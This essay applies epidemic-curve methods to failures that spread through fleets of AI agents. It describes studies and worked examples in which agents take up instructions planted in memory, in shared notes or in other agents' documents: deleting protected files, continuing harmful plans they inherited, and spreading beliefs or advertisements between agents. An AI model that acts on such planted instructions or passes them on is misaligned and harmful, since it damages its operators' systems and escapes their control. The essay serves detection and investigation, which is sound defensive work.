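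A fixed rule can at least make the classification consistent. *Emergence of New Norovirus Variants on Spring Cruise Ships* looked for a roughly lognormal curve with cases clustered within 1.5 times the range of incubation periods. Investigators suspected that the 2006 outbreaks it examined had a common source because several ships had the same distinctive strain. More detailed typing found the strain on land across Europe, so the ships were part of a wider epidemic. Algorithms can also classify curves, but *A Dirichlet process model for classifying and forecasting epidemic curves* tests whether a program can recognise an epidemic unlike those in its library, which is a different problem from telling point-source outbreaks from propagated ones.

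### What the successful readings had in common

The clearest successes depended on a known incubation period and reliable onset dates. *Foodborne norovirus outbreak* describes a camp where 44 people fell ill between 14 and 17 July 2005, most of them on the first day. Norovirus symptoms appear about 10 to 50 hours after exposure. The investigators subtracted 10 hours from the onsets of the first cases and 50 hours from those on 15 July, and estimated that people were exposed at lunch on 13 July. In Sverdlovsk, the same calculation would have misled investigators because the accepted incubation period was much too short.

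The shorter the incubation period, the more accurate the onset dates must be. At the camp, recording every onset a day late would have led investigators to suspect lunch on the wrong day. In a measles outbreak with waves 11 days apart, an error of one day would hardly matter. Reporting dates are a poor substitute for onset dates when a disease spreads quickly. At Amoy Gardens, onsets peaked on 24 March, but the hospital did not notify the health department of the first 15 suspected cases until 26 March. A chart by notification date would have started two days after the real peak.

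## What counts as onset when the case is an AI agent?

An operator plotting an epidemic curve of agent failures could date the onset of each case from any of four events: the agent's first contact with the suspect content, the first sign in its reasoning or memory that it has adopted that content, its first prohibited action, or the first visible damage. These events may be seconds or days apart, and the choice between them can change the curve's shape as well as its position.

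### Four candidate events

Suppose that at 10:02 one of the 200 agents opens a shared-memory note that wrongly describes old backup files as safe to remove. By 10:04 the agent has added deleting them to its written plan, but it finishes other work first and deletes its first protected file at 10:50. Nobody notices until 14:00, when a scheduled job tries to read the file and fails. In the table, a turn is one round of reasoning and action.

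| Candidate for onset | Time | Agent's turn | What the operator needs to date it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contact | 10:02 | 6 | A record of what the agent read |
| First adoption | 10:04 | 8 | The agent's reasoning or memory, and someone to judge it |
| First prohibited action | 10:50 | 61 | Tool calls and a list of protected files |
| First visible damage | 14:00 | None, as the agent has finished | A failed job, an error report or a complaint |

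Now suppose the rest of the fleet does much the same. All 200 agents open the note between 10:00 and 10:15 and adopt its advice within a few minutes, so a curve of first contacts or adoptions has one narrow peak. They reach the clean-up stage at different times, so the curve of first deletions is a low hump from 10:20 to 13:30. At 14:00 the scheduled job looks for all the missing files, so a curve of visible damage is a single bar of 200 cases. An operator who saw only that bar might look for a cause just before 14:00, hours after the agents had read the note.

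The onset of a case can be dated to when the agent adopts what the note says or to its first prohibited action. First contact with the note is the exposure, so it cannot also be the onset, and an agent may read the note and ignore it. Visible damage is also unsuitable because its timing depends on when somebody needs the file, which has little to do with the agent.

Adoption is closer to the moment when the agent's behaviour changes, but dating it takes judgement. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) track false claims through teams of agents and count a claim as adopted only when an agent commits to it or relies on it. Repeating a claim in order to reject it does not count. An agent can also adopt a claim it never mentions, if its conclusion would fail without it. In that case a judge has to work out what the agent would have concluded otherwise, and two judges could easily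 date the adoption to different turns.

A prohibited action is easier to date because the tool call has a timestamp. The operator still has to decide whether a blocked attempt counts. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) calls a session "exposed" once it has received unsafe material and "infected" once it proposes or carries out a harmful next step, but its experiment scores only harm that the agent carried out. In a study of spread, a blocked attempt should count because the agent had already taken up the plan and could pass it on. In the example, a workable case definition would be "an agent that issued a command to delete a protected file between 9:00 and 17:00". This definition leaves out the note, which is the suspected cause.

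*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of onset matters in practice. The study examined 1,184 failed runs of coding agents built on seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. It dated three events: the decisive error, which determined the eventual failure; the point after which the agent never recovered; and the first observable sign of trouble. An AI model drafted the labels and two people checked each run. The median was step 7 for the decisive error, about step 12 for the point of no recovery and about step 16 for the first observable sign. In one run, a command to enter a project folder failed at step 2 without an error message. The agent then built an entire website in the wrong place, and the first error message appeared at step 23.

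Changing the definition of onset changes the curve's shape as well as its position. The medians for the decisive error and the point of no recovery are about five steps apart, but the median gap within a run is only one step. There is no gap in 39 per cent of runs, and a gap of more than ten steps in a fifth of them. A curve based on the later event would therefore have a longer tail. A curve of visible damage would omit the runs that never produced an observable sign.

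### Where one agent ends and the next begins

Many assistants work in sessions. Each session starts with an empty context, and a memory system supplies notes from earlier sessions. An operator could count the assistant as one case however often it fails, or count each failed session as a separate case.

The two counts can differ widely. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) placed a single harmful instruction in something an assistant read, then followed the assistant through later sessions. In one test, the assistant's memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations. With a memory system called Memora, the assistant acted on the instruction in at least one later session in 45 per cent of runs, but in only 5 per cent of all later sessions.

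The choice also affects how a delay is classified. Suppose an assistant reads an instruction in session 1 and acts on it in session 20. If the assistant is one agent, the incubation period is 19 sessions. If each session is a separate agent, session 20 was exposed only when the memory system supplied the stored instruction, and its incubation period may be a minute. The rest of the delay is then part of the time the instruction took to pass between agents. If session 1 stored the instruction without acting on it, that session resembles the typhoid carrier in Hanford.

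An agent instance has its own task and context, so the second way of counting is the consistent one. Wu and colleagues also treat each active session as a separate unit, because the same model can behave normally in one session while behaving dangerously in another. A log that identifies the assistant but not the session would not show this difference.

### Why there is no fixed incubation period

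Each disease in Sartwell's study had a typical incubation period, with a fairly regular spread around it. Agents have no comparable typical delay between reading a bad instruction and acting on it. An agent can act in its next turn, or much later, when its task gives it a reason to. If two agents read the note about backup files at 10:02, one may be about to clean up a folder and could act on the note right away, while the other spends the morning writing documentation and has no reason to use it yet.

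The delay between exposure and onset can be short. In a conversation published in *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), one agent persuades another to advertise a cryptocurrency and pass the request on. The second agent receives the full instructions in turn 4. In turn 5 it copies them into the file that guides its future behaviour and creates the advertisement.

Memory makes much longer delays possible. In the basic MemoryDojo tests, which used GPT-5.6 Luna, the agent took the harmful action in the same session as it read the instruction in 21 to 25 per cent of runs. It did so in at least one later session in 15 to 46 per cent of runs, depending on the memory system. In sequences of up to 60 tasks, an agent using one of these systems, Letta, took the action in about 15 per cent of tasks throughout, including those more than 30 sessions after exposure. *Hidden in Memory*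 (2026) likewise found that assistants including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could store a false memory and use it after the original content had gone.

A stored instruction also has no effect until an agent retrieves it and acts on it. Four of the five memory systems in the basic tests saved some version of the instruction in about 98 per cent of runs. They retrieved it for 33 to 90 per cent of later tasks, and agents then acted on it in only about a quarter of those tasks. Storage and retrieval are therefore poor proxies for onset, although a log should record both. The paper reports the share of tasks affected at each distance from exposure, not the first affected task in each run, so its results do not provide a distribution of incubation periods.

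These delays weaken two methods that work for disease. Counting back from a peak requires a typical incubation period, and an operator who estimates one from test copies of the agent must give them the same mix of tasks as the fleet. The operator also cannot assume that cases will stop within one maximum incubation period of withdrawing a bad instruction, because there may be no obvious maximum if copies of the instruction remain in memory.

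### How far an error travels before the symptom

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced errors from origin to symptom in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Of these, 29 came from Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs specialist agents, 59 from CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a team of experts, and seven from a mixed collection. A separate instance of Claude read each run and recorded the earliest error whose consequences reached the final failure.

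The median number of recorded hops between origin and symptom was five, with a range of two to eight. A hop is a point where the system reused the wrong information, such as when a mistaken belief entered a plan or a message. Several hops can occur within one agent, so five hops do not necessarily mean five generations of cases.

Measured in steps, the median distance was 5.5, the mean 17.9 and the maximum 126. These figures cover the 88 runs from the two main systems, as does the breakdown by type of error:

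| Type of error | Runs | Median steps from origin to symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision despite adequate information | 35 | 6 |
| Fabricated fact, result or input | 25 | 5 |
| Misread or ignored observation | 10 | 8.5 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that a team usually accepts and reports a fabricated fact within a few turns, while it carries a misread observation for longer. The difference may instead come from the systems. About 23 of the 25 fabrications occurred in CaptainAgent, where the median run lasted only nine steps, compared with 33 in Magentic-One, so most fabrications had few steps in which to spread. There were also very few misread observations to compare.

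A symptom is defined as the step at which the system issues its failing answer as final, or the step at which the run ends, so longer runs tend to produce longer distances between error and symptom. The median distance was 18 steps in Magentic-One and five in CaptainAgent, in each case a little over half the median run length. In 55 per cent of the Magentic-One runs, the surrounding software supplied the final answer, typically after the model provider's content filter had stopped the orchestrator. In those runs, the timing of the symptom is weak evidence of how the error developed.

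The step where a failure began is also uncertain. People had already labelled the decisive mistake in the 88 runs from the two main systems. Claude chose the same step in 40 of them, an earlier step in 37 and a later one in 11. Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions, because the people looked for the step whose correction would have prevented the failure, while Claude looked for the first deviation that led to it. But nobody has checked Claude's labels against human labels made under the same rules. An operator who builds a curve from such labels should try both definitions and check whether the curve keeps its shape.

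### Infection without a date

Some experiments show that agents can take up harmful behaviour from others but do not show how long this takes. Wu and colleagues' benchmark, RogueHandoff-20, contains 20 scenarios, including incident response, refunds and medical privacy. Each agent faced every scenario as an ordinary task, as a direct request to do harm, and as unfinished work in which an earlier agent had already begun the harmful plan. In the last version, the new agent's only instruction was to continue.

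Across the four models in the main comparison, agents did harm in 0 to 5 per cent of ordinary tasks, 10 to 90 per cent of direct requests and 40 to 95 per cent of inherited tasks. For deepseek-v4-flash, the rates were 5, 40 and 85 per cent respectively. Agents that rarely start harmful behaviour may therefore often continue it, which is one of the conditions for transmission. With only 20 runs per model in each condition, the individual percentages are rough.

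The results give no onset curve. Every agent received the unsafe history at the start of its run, and the score records whether the agent did harm, but not how many turns that took. The experiment also stops after one handoff, so there are no serial intervals to measure. Wu and colleagues say they have not demonstrated a cascade.

In a further test, deepseek-v4-flash did no harm in any of 60 runs when it received only the first quarter, half or three quarters of the unsafe history. This does not show resistance, since the agent timed out or left the task unresolved in all 60 runs. When it received the complete history, which ended in a harmful command awaiting execution, it did harm in 85 per cent of runs. An agent that reads a plan in instalments may therefore have no single moment of exposure, and the last instalment may matter most.

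*Mind Viruses* also records whether an agent was infected better than it records when. In its coding experiments, six agents worked on a software project for 30 turns each, and one of them began with instructions to spread a belief, such as devotion to whales or to AI supremacy. At the end, an AI judge scored each of the other agents' memory files from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as infection. Papadopoulos and colleagues had tried judging the agents' conduct during the run but found the results noisy.

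Timestamps on the memory files would not fully solve this. Each agent received a warning that its context was about to disappear and had one last turn to write down what mattered to it. An agent that adopted the belief in turn 5 might have recorded it only in that last turn, so the warning could have caused a peak in the curve of memory entries.

The paper's chain experiments follow infections for up to ten hops and report the proportion infected at each hop, but they do not report hop times either. At each hop, an infected agent and a new one interacted for ten turns each, and the judge decided at the end whether the new agent was infected. Every hop lasted one episode by design, so the interval between generations does not show how fast the idea would spread elsewhere. The published transcripts could be used to work out the turn at which each agent adopted the idea.

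In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), harmful instructions spread between simulated personal assistants through the documents their users exchange. In the larger simulations, the instructions reached 60 to 80 per cent of GPT-5.6 Luna assistants, in chains of up to eight hops. An assistant reads or writes only when its user asks, so the users' schedule largely determines the intervals between cases. The paper separates assistants that read the original document from those that picked up the instructions from another assistant's work. An investigator needs the same distinction to tell primary cases from secondary ones.

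### When one exposure is not enough

The serial interval assumes that each case has one parent. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, found that an agent may need to see several others endorse a claim before adopting it. They told each agent how many of its ten peers had accepted a claim, such as a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston, and measured the probability that the agent would accept it too. The probability rose in an S-shaped curve as the number of endorsements increased. For a plausible claim, it reached 50 per cent at three endorsements if the peers were experts, and at an interpolated 9.4 if they were unreliable. Agents told to be credulous needed one endorsement, and those told to be highly sceptical never adopted the claim.

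Suppose an agent needs three endorsements to adopt a claim and reads them at 10:00, 10:20 and 11:00. Its incubation period could start at any of those times. Because the agent needed all three, each endorser is partly responsible, and the case has three serial intervals. The operator could date exposure from the third endorsement, when the agent had seen enough to adopt the claim, but should keep the other two in the log. When estimating the reproduction number, the operator could reasonably attribute a third of the case to each endorser, so that the case counts only once.

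Requiring several endorsements also changes the spacing of cases. If endorsements arrive at random, ten minutes apart on average, the third arrives after 30 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of about 17 minutes. This wait varies less, relative to its length, than the wait for a single endorsement, but it still varies too much to produce separate waves. In a growing outbreak, endorsements also arrive faster over time, so later agents wait less.

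On a message board that every agent reads, a claim could spread abruptly if many agents adopt it only after three others have endorsed it. Three agents might adopt the claim and post it at scattered times during the morning. Every agent that needs three endorsements could then adopt it the next time it checks the board. The curve would have a few early cases and then one sharp peak, much like the curve from a shared trigger, even though every case in the peak came from transmission.

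Banerjee and Moghaddas did not test this inference from the adoption results. Their agents saw a single total of endorsements, rather than endorsements arriving one at a time over an hour. The models were also small (three and seven billion parameters), and larger ones may respond differently. Their simulations of 30 agents do support the general idea that reinforcement matters. Claims reached an average of 67 per cent of agents in networks where neighbours shared many contacts, and 43 per cent in more random networks.

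### Clock time or turns

Most of these experiments measure time in steps, turns, rounds or sessions, and none reports incubation periods in minutes or hours. Measuring incubation in turns has the advantage of excluding pauses unrelated to the agent's behaviour, such as waiting for a person to approve a command.

Turn counts can be a misleading measure of time. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that sent a question to the wrong colleague and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. The whole run had 98 actions in 22 minutes, or about one every 13 seconds. An agent that paused until a reply arrived could have waited just as long in a single turn.

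Clock time is a better axis than turn number for a fleet's epidemic curve. A faulty update at 9:00 reaches all the agents at once, but an agent that started at 8:00 may be on turn 200 and one that started at 8:55 on turn 15. Plotting onsets by turn would scatter the cases and could hide the shared trigger.

The opposite error is to attribute a peak to a shared trigger when it comes from the work itself. Agents that follow the same routine may all go wrong at the same stage, whatever the date. In half of the runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the decisive error had occurred by step 7, although the runs were separate and collected from May 2025 onward. These errors cluster early when plotted by turn, even though they could have happened months apart.

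Rounds may also be too coarse to show waves. Xie and colleagues let all the agents in a team update once per round, so a false claim can pass from one agent to the next in a single round. If it usually does, each bar on the chart contains roughly one generation, leaving no room for a dip between waves. Applying CDC's rule of thumb for bar width would require onset times within the round.

Clock times can also reveal coordination that turn counts would miss. Papadopoulos and colleagues plotted posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that urged readers to post in a particular forum and repeat the invitation. Seven accounts produced most of these posts and posted at the same regular intervals, which suggests that one person was running them. A few other agents followed the instructions, but they stopped soon after the seven accounts did. There was no evidence that the invitation had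 spread from them to others.

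## How do schedules and batch launches imitate or hide waves?

An agent can fail only while it is running, so whatever determines when agents run also shapes the epidemic curve. If agents start in groups, a shared trigger can produce evenly spaced waves. Many generations of transmission can fit into a single bar of the curve when agents respond to one another within seconds.

### Where the rhythm comes from

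Many agents run on a heartbeat, a timer that wakes them at set intervals to read their inputs and act. In April 2026, agents on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running AI assistants, woke every 30 or 60 minutes by default. OpenClaw's *Automation schedules* shows that ordinary scheduled jobs had replaced the heartbeat by December, but these jobs can still wake an agent at fixed intervals.

Unconnected agents may also run at the same time because people choose similar schedules. According to GitHub's *Fuzzy Schedule Time Syntax Specification*, developers often pick convenient times such as midnight or the start of an hour, which overloads servers. Schedulers therefore spread the jobs out. OpenClaw delays jobs set for the start of every hour by up to five minutes. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, delays most recurring tasks by up to half the interval between runs, to a maximum of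 30 minutes.

Claude Code delays a task scheduled at regular intervals by the same amount every time, so agents keep running in the same order. Suppose agent A always runs at ten past the hour and agent B at 25 past. If both read the same bad file, A will fail 15 minutes before B, which looks as though A had infected B.

Docker's *Scheduler Tool* counts intervals from the moment an agent creates the schedule, so if 100 agents each create an hourly schedule at 14:07, they will all run at 15:07, 16:07 and so on. An operator may also start many agents on similar work at once, as OpenAI did in July 2026. Agents launched together tend to reach the same difficult step at about the same time, so repeated launches can produce repeated peaks.

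Staged rollouts can imitate a growing outbreak. If a faulty update reaches 10 agents at 9:00, another 40 at 10:00 and the other 150 at 11:00, the curve has three waves, each larger than the last. Working hours can split a single outbreak in two. OpenClaw lets operators confine an agent to certain hours, such as 9:00 to 22:00. If a bad file appears at 21:45, some agents will read it that evening and the rest the next morning.

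Rate limits and queues spread cases out. If a faulty update affects 600 agents but the model provider lets only 100 of them run each hour, the failures will last six hours. Some limits also produce bursts. Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* describes hourly caps on agents triggered by events on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Once an account reaches its cap, the service drops further events until the next window begins. A busy account could therefore start a burst of agents early in each window and none later.

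Interruptions can instead make agents run together. Solace's *Scheduling Tasks (Experimental)* describes a scheduler that runs a missed task once when the service returns, if the task is less than ten minutes late. After a five-minute outage, every task that came due during the outage could run at the same time. An investigator could also cause a peak by accident, because a manual wake-up in the April version of OpenClaw immediately ran every agent with a heartbeat.

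People sometimes change agents' schedules by hand. For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers set agents to wake every 20 minutes for a week on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. When sessions hit rate limits or ran short of server resources, the researchers restarted them manually, sometimes at a faster or slower pace. Each agent completed about 400 sessions instead of the 504 that an uninterrupted schedule would have produced.

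### Four waves without transmission

Suppose a person saves a bad instruction in a shared file at 9:00. The fleet has four cohorts of 100 agents each, which wake at 9:30, 10:30, 11:30 and 12:30. Each agent opens the file on waking and fails within a few minutes. The curve has four equal waves an hour apart, although no agent has influenced another.

A transmission model would fit most of this curve. With a serial interval of an hour and a reproduction number of one, each wave would produce the next. The model could not explain why 100 agents failed together at 9:30 with no earlier case. A mixed outbreak could explain this if the file caused only the first wave and the failure then spread from agent to agent.

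The width of the waves can help distinguish transmission from a schedule. If the first wave has a standard deviation of three minutes and the serial interval has a standard deviation of five minutes, three generations of transmission would widen the fourth wave to a standard deviation of about nine minutes. Cohorts waking on a timer would produce four waves of equal width. Width can't distinguish the two if agents read one another's notes only on waking, because the timer would then keep every generation narrow.

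The log should be more informative than the curve here. If the second cohort read only the text that the person saved at 9:00, the first cohort cannot have infected the second through the file. If agents in the first cohort had copied the instruction into their own notes and the second cohort read those too, the failure could have come from either the person's text or the first cohort. The operator should also check whether a person or an agent wrote the file, since the curve would be the same either way.

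### Ten generations in one bar

Suppose one agent fails and each case infects two others after 20 seconds. The number of new failures doubles each generation, reaching 1,024 in the tenth generation after the first case. By then, 2,047 agents have failed in 200 seconds. On a chart with five-minute bars, the whole outbreak can fit into one bar, and an operator would probably suspect a faulty update.

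Even if the outbreak crosses the boundary between two bars, the chart will seldom show separate waves, because half the cases are in the last generation and three-quarters are in the last two. If the outbreak begins at a random point within a bar, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least seven-eighths of the cases will fall into one bar.

If the incubation period takes up most of the 20-second serial interval, CDC's rule of thumb would call for bars about five seconds wide. If the serial interval were perfectly regular, the chart would show 11 separate spikes, each twice as tall as the last. But if the interval has a standard deviation of about three seconds, a sixth of its mean, the waves merge after about five generations, when only 63 agents have failed. Narrow bars would therefore mainly show that cases double every 20 seconds and then stop, which is still more informative than a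 single bar.

Agents can reply to each other within seconds. *Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026) analysed 223,316 comments from Moltbook's first week. When a comment received a reply, the median delay was 4.55 seconds, and 98 per cent of first replies came within five minutes. A chart with five-minute bars would therefore hide the order of most exchanges.

Conversations in the same data show no sign of having multiplied in this way. Fewer than one in ten comments received a direct reply. Comments made directly on a post received 0.15 replies each on average, and replies to those comments received 0.008, so most exchanges ended almost at once. Replying is also a much smaller step than adopting a bad instruction and acting on it. Eziz adds that batched or scheduled activity could account for some of the speed, in which case the delay would partly reflect how someone had programmed the accounts.

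### What regular posting shows

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used heartbeats to look for human involvement in Moltbook posts. Under the site's instructions, agents were to wait at least four hours between visits. Li reasoned that an agent acting on its own would post at regular intervals and that human prompting would make its timing irregular.

The measure was the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals between an account's posts divided by their mean. An account that posts exactly every four hours scores 0, and one that posts at random times scores about 1. Li collected two weeks of posts and comments from 55,932 accounts, but only 9,838 had the five posts needed for a score.

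| Li's class | Coefficient of variation | Accounts | Share of scored accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very regular | Below 0.3 | 584 | 5.9% |
| Regular | 0.3 to 0.5 | 926 | 9.4% |
| Mixed | 0.5 to 1.0 | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Irregular | 1.0 to 2.0 | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| Very irregular | Above 2.0 | 1,665 | 16.9% |

Li treats a score below 0.5 as a sign that the agent was acting autonomously and a score above 1 as a sign of human influence. But an agent with a regular heartbeat may still post irregularly, because it can wake and decide to post nothing. If it posts with probability p each time it wakes, its score is √(1 − p). An agent that posts half the times it wakes scores 0.71, which puts it in the mixed class even though it wakes at perfectly regular intervals.

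Interruptions raise the score further. An account that posted every four hours, ten times before a 44-hour outage and ten times after it, would score about 1.5 and count as irregular. Li describes removing only intervals shorter than a second, so the calculation appears to include outages like this one.

Li's main test of the method used a shutdown of Moltbook after a security breach. When the site reopened, agents needed new login credentials. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall, and Li concluded that people's accounts had returned first. But any account that posted both before and after the shutdown had a long gap in its record, which could have made it look irregular whoever ran it.

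The reported figures also conflict. The classes in the table put the overall share of irregular accounts at 54.8 per cent, which would make the difference smaller. Elsewhere Li concludes that heartbeat agents returned before human operators, citing a rise in the share of regular accounts from 9.2 per cent before the shutdown to 47.9 per cent just after it. Li says the shutdown lasted 44 hours, but the stated start and end times are 68 hours apart. Eziz's archive contains comments from early on 2 February, more than a day before Li says the site reopened.

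Li had no accounts of known type to check the classification against. A low score is good evidence that a timer controlled when an account posted, but a person could have set the timer and written the words. Four accounts on Moltbook made 131,399 comments, and almost all of the comments with usable timestamps were posted on a single day. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds. Li attributes this to a script, but someone looking only at the times could mistake the 12 seconds for a serial interval.

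Regular posting also reveals little about how a failure reached an agent. An agent that wakes every four hours would post equally regularly whether it had read a file that its operator had corrupted or copied another agent's mistake.

Agents can each have a regular heartbeat without all waking at the same time. Eziz looked for a shared four-hour rhythm in 63.5 hours of Moltbook comments and measured 0.03 on a scale from 0 (activity spread evenly over the four-hour cycle) to 1 (all activity at the same point in the cycle). The pattern was statistically significant because there were so many comments, but it would hardly be visible on a chart. Eziz could not observe individual heartbeats, so many agents may have kept a regular rhythm while waking at different times.

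Whether heartbeats create waves or hide them depends on whether the agents wake at the same time. If agents wake every four hours at scattered times, the wait between a bad post and a reader's next visit is between zero and four hours, with a mean of two hours and a standard deviation of about 1.2. The rule of thumb for separate waves then gives a limit of less than one. A post that every agent reads would produce a plateau lasting four hours. If all the agents woke at the same moment, generations would be exactly four hours apart and the waves would never merge.

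### When the schedule sets the serial interval

The simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus* show how much a schedule can determine the timing of real transmission. The largest had 30 assistants and up to 60 time steps, and a fixed schedule set which assistant would read or write which document at each step. Three assistants began with a document containing harmful instructions. The researchers ran three such simulations with each of four models and worked out which assistant had infected which.

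Each assistant infected in the first 15 steps infected 1.7 others on average, ranging from 1.3 to 2.1 across models. Those infected in steps 16 to 30 each infected between 0.4 and 0.9 others on average. The paper attributes the fall to the shrinking number of uninfected assistants.

The generation interval, the time from one infection to an infection it caused, had a median of about ten steps, and the middle half ranged from 7 to 16. The paper attributes the interval mainly to how often the schedule gave assistants turns, and two results support this. The time of an assistant's first turn correlated with its time of infection at 0.96. The median interval was also nine or ten steps for every model, although some models took up the instructions much more readily than others.

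Intervals this variable should not produce waves. Their standard deviation is probably about seven steps, so the rule of thumb again gives a limit of less than one. The number of infected assistants did grow fairly steadily, by about one every two steps. Most cases came from documents that other assistants had written, but an operator who saw such a flat curve might suspect a continuous common source.

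In one run, a chain of infections paused for 23 steps, then reached five more assistants because infected documents were still in use. On an epidemic curve, these late cases could look like a separate outbreak with a new trigger.

The reproduction numbers are rough, since each model had only 19 to 30 early infections and one assistant infected 19 others. The researchers also inferred the source of each infection from timing, as the last document the assistant had read from an infected assistant or from the original three before it was infected itself. The intervals cannot be converted into hours, because they would halve in real time if people gave their assistants work twice as often, even if each case still infected the same number of others.

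### Correcting for the schedule

One correction is to plot each onset by the time since the agent last woke or launched. In the example with four cohorts, all 400 cases then form one peak a few minutes after waking. The start times should come from the log, because tasks may not start when planned. Anthropic describes a Claude Code task scheduled for 7 and 37 minutes past the hour that runs at 21 and 51 minutes past.

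The plot by clock time is still necessary because it can reveal a faulty update that reached agents while they were working. A peak just after waking suggests that agents encountered the cause when they woke, but it does not show whether the cause was in a person's file or in a note from the previous cohort.

When the fleet changes size, the operator needs a rate instead of a count, calculated by dividing the onsets in each period by the number of agents at risk. These are the agents that are running, could encounter the suspected cause and have not already failed. Suppose 20 of 100 at-risk agents fail in one hour and, after a large launch, 200 of 1,000 fail in the next. Cases rise tenfold, but the rate is 20 per cent in both hours, so the rise is not evidence of transmission. When no agents are running, the rate cannot be calculated, and a gap in the curve shows only that the fleet was idle.

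Rates are most useful when the same agents wake several times. The table shows two fleets of 100 agents, and all the agents in each fleet wake together every hour. In one fleet, a shared file gives each unaffected agent a 20 per cent chance of failing each time it wakes. In the other, agents pass the failure on through notes, and the number of new cases doubles at each waking.

| Waking | Shared file: new cases / at risk | Rate | Transmission: new cases / at risk | Rate |
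|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 / 100 | 20% | 5 / 100 | 5% |
| 2 | 16 / 80 | 20% | 10 / 95 | 11% |
| 3 | 13 / 64 | 20% | 20 / 85 | 24% |
| 4 | 10 / 51 | 20% | 40 / 65 | 62% |

Both fleets show hourly waves, but the failure rate rises only in the fleet with transmission. Real data would be harder to interpret. If some agents are more susceptible than others, they will tend to fail early, and the failure rate from a shared file will decline. A rising rate could also come from a change in the work, such as more clean-up tasks in the afternoon. A steady rate does not rule out transmission, because one failed agent could write a single note that then affects the others just as the shared file does.

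The denominator must also account for how long the log covers each agent. An agent launched ten minutes before the log ends has not had an hour in which to fail. Eziz faced the same problem in calculating the share of comments that received a reply within an hour, and excluded unanswered comments with less than an hour of subsequent data. That share was 9.8 per cent, while 9.6 per cent of all comments received a reply at any time in the data. The correction is small here because replies were so fast, but it could be large for failures that take hours to appear.

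Agents may also differ in how much they run, which can look like a difference in susceptibility. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, well-connected assistants, whose documents had more readers, usually became infected earlier, but they also had earlier and more frequent turns. The apparent difference in susceptibility almost disappeared among assistants with at least five turns, where 93 per cent of the well-connected ones and 92 per cent of the others eventually became infected.

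The operator can also compare the spacing of the waves with the schedule, which helps most when the two differ. If all the agents wake together once an hour but failures peak every 25 minutes, the schedule alone cannot explain the peaks. If failures also peak once an hour, the operator learns little from the comparison, because agents that read one another's notes only on waking would also pass failures on once an hour.

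Randomising when agents wake is a more thorough remedy. If each of the 400 agents had woken at a random moment between 9:00 and 13:00, the bad file would have caused about 100 failures an hour, without regular waves. A stagger of up to five minutes would leave the hourly waves clearly visible. Scattering the wake times once and keeping them would remove the waves but preserve the order in which agents run, while drawing new times for every cycle would break up the order too. GitHub's *Schedule Syntax* describes the fixed kind of scattering, in which the path of a workflow's file determines its daily time.

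Random waking also allows a fairer comparison between agents. If the file is the only cause and the work stays the same all day, an agent that wakes at 12:50 should be no more likely to fail than one that wakes at 9:10. If failed agents leave bad notes behind, the later agent has more of them to read and should be more likely to fail. But random waits make the serial interval more variable, so real waves disappear along with the false ones. The operator must also have randomised the schedule before the incident, and some jobs, such as a report due at nine, cannot run at random times.

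## How does late or incomplete detection change the curve?

If an operator plots failures by when they were noticed, the epidemic curve reflects the detection process as well as the outbreak. Delays that vary from case to case blur the waves together. Scans and searches can also create false waves. The latest cases are missing because nobody has found them yet.

### Three times for one failure

In the backup-file example, an agent deleted its first protected file at 10:50, which is the onset time. If the agent's machine sends its records to a central log on the hour, the logging time is 11:00. Nobody noticed the deletion until 14:00, which is the detection time.

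OpenTelemetry's *Logs Data Model*, a standard for log records, has an optional field for the time an event occurred and another field for the time the logging system observed it. For systems that can store only one time, the standard recommends the event time if it exists and the observed time otherwise. Google Cloud's *OTLP log record to log entry mapping* follows the same order, with the time the entry arrived as a last resort. A single column of timestamps can therefore mix onset times with logging times. If only half the machines in a fleet record event times, one burst of failures could appear as two.

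The US case list for COVID-19 had a similar problem. Jahja, Chin and Tibshirani (2021) found in *Real-Time Estimation of COVID-19 Infections* that 54 per cent of its rows had no date of symptom onset. When the report date was missing, the onset date sometimes took its place, which made the delay from onset to report look like zero. Nearly all of California's complete records had a delay of zero, while none of Delaware's did. Jahja and colleagues left out every record with a zero delay because they could not tell a same-day report from a missing date.

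### How much delay hides the waves

If every case has the same detection delay, the whole curve moves later and keeps its shape. If the delays vary independently, with standard deviation d, their variance adds to that of each wave. Generation n then has a standard deviation of √(ns² + d²), where s is the standard deviation of the serial interval. Under the earlier rule for when waves merge, neighbouring waves stay distinct only while the mean serial interval m satisfies:

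m > 2√(ns² + d²), or equivalently n < (m²/4 − d²) / s²

The table applies this to a serial interval with a mean of 60 minutes and a standard deviation of 10 minutes.

| Standard deviation of detection delay (d) | Distinct waves | Height of first wave, relative to the average level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 min | About 9 | 2.4 times |
| 10 min | About 8 | 1.7 times |
| 20 min | 4 or 5 | 1.13 times |
| 25 min | 2 | 1.04 times |
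| 30 min | None | 1.01 times |

Each case has only one detection delay, so this extra variance does not build up from one generation to the next. But it widens the first waves, which would otherwise be the clearest. When d is 20 minutes, the first wave is as wide as the fifth would be without any delay, and in a fleet of 200 agents, chance variation would probably hide that first wave. Once d reaches half the mean serial interval, no waves remain.

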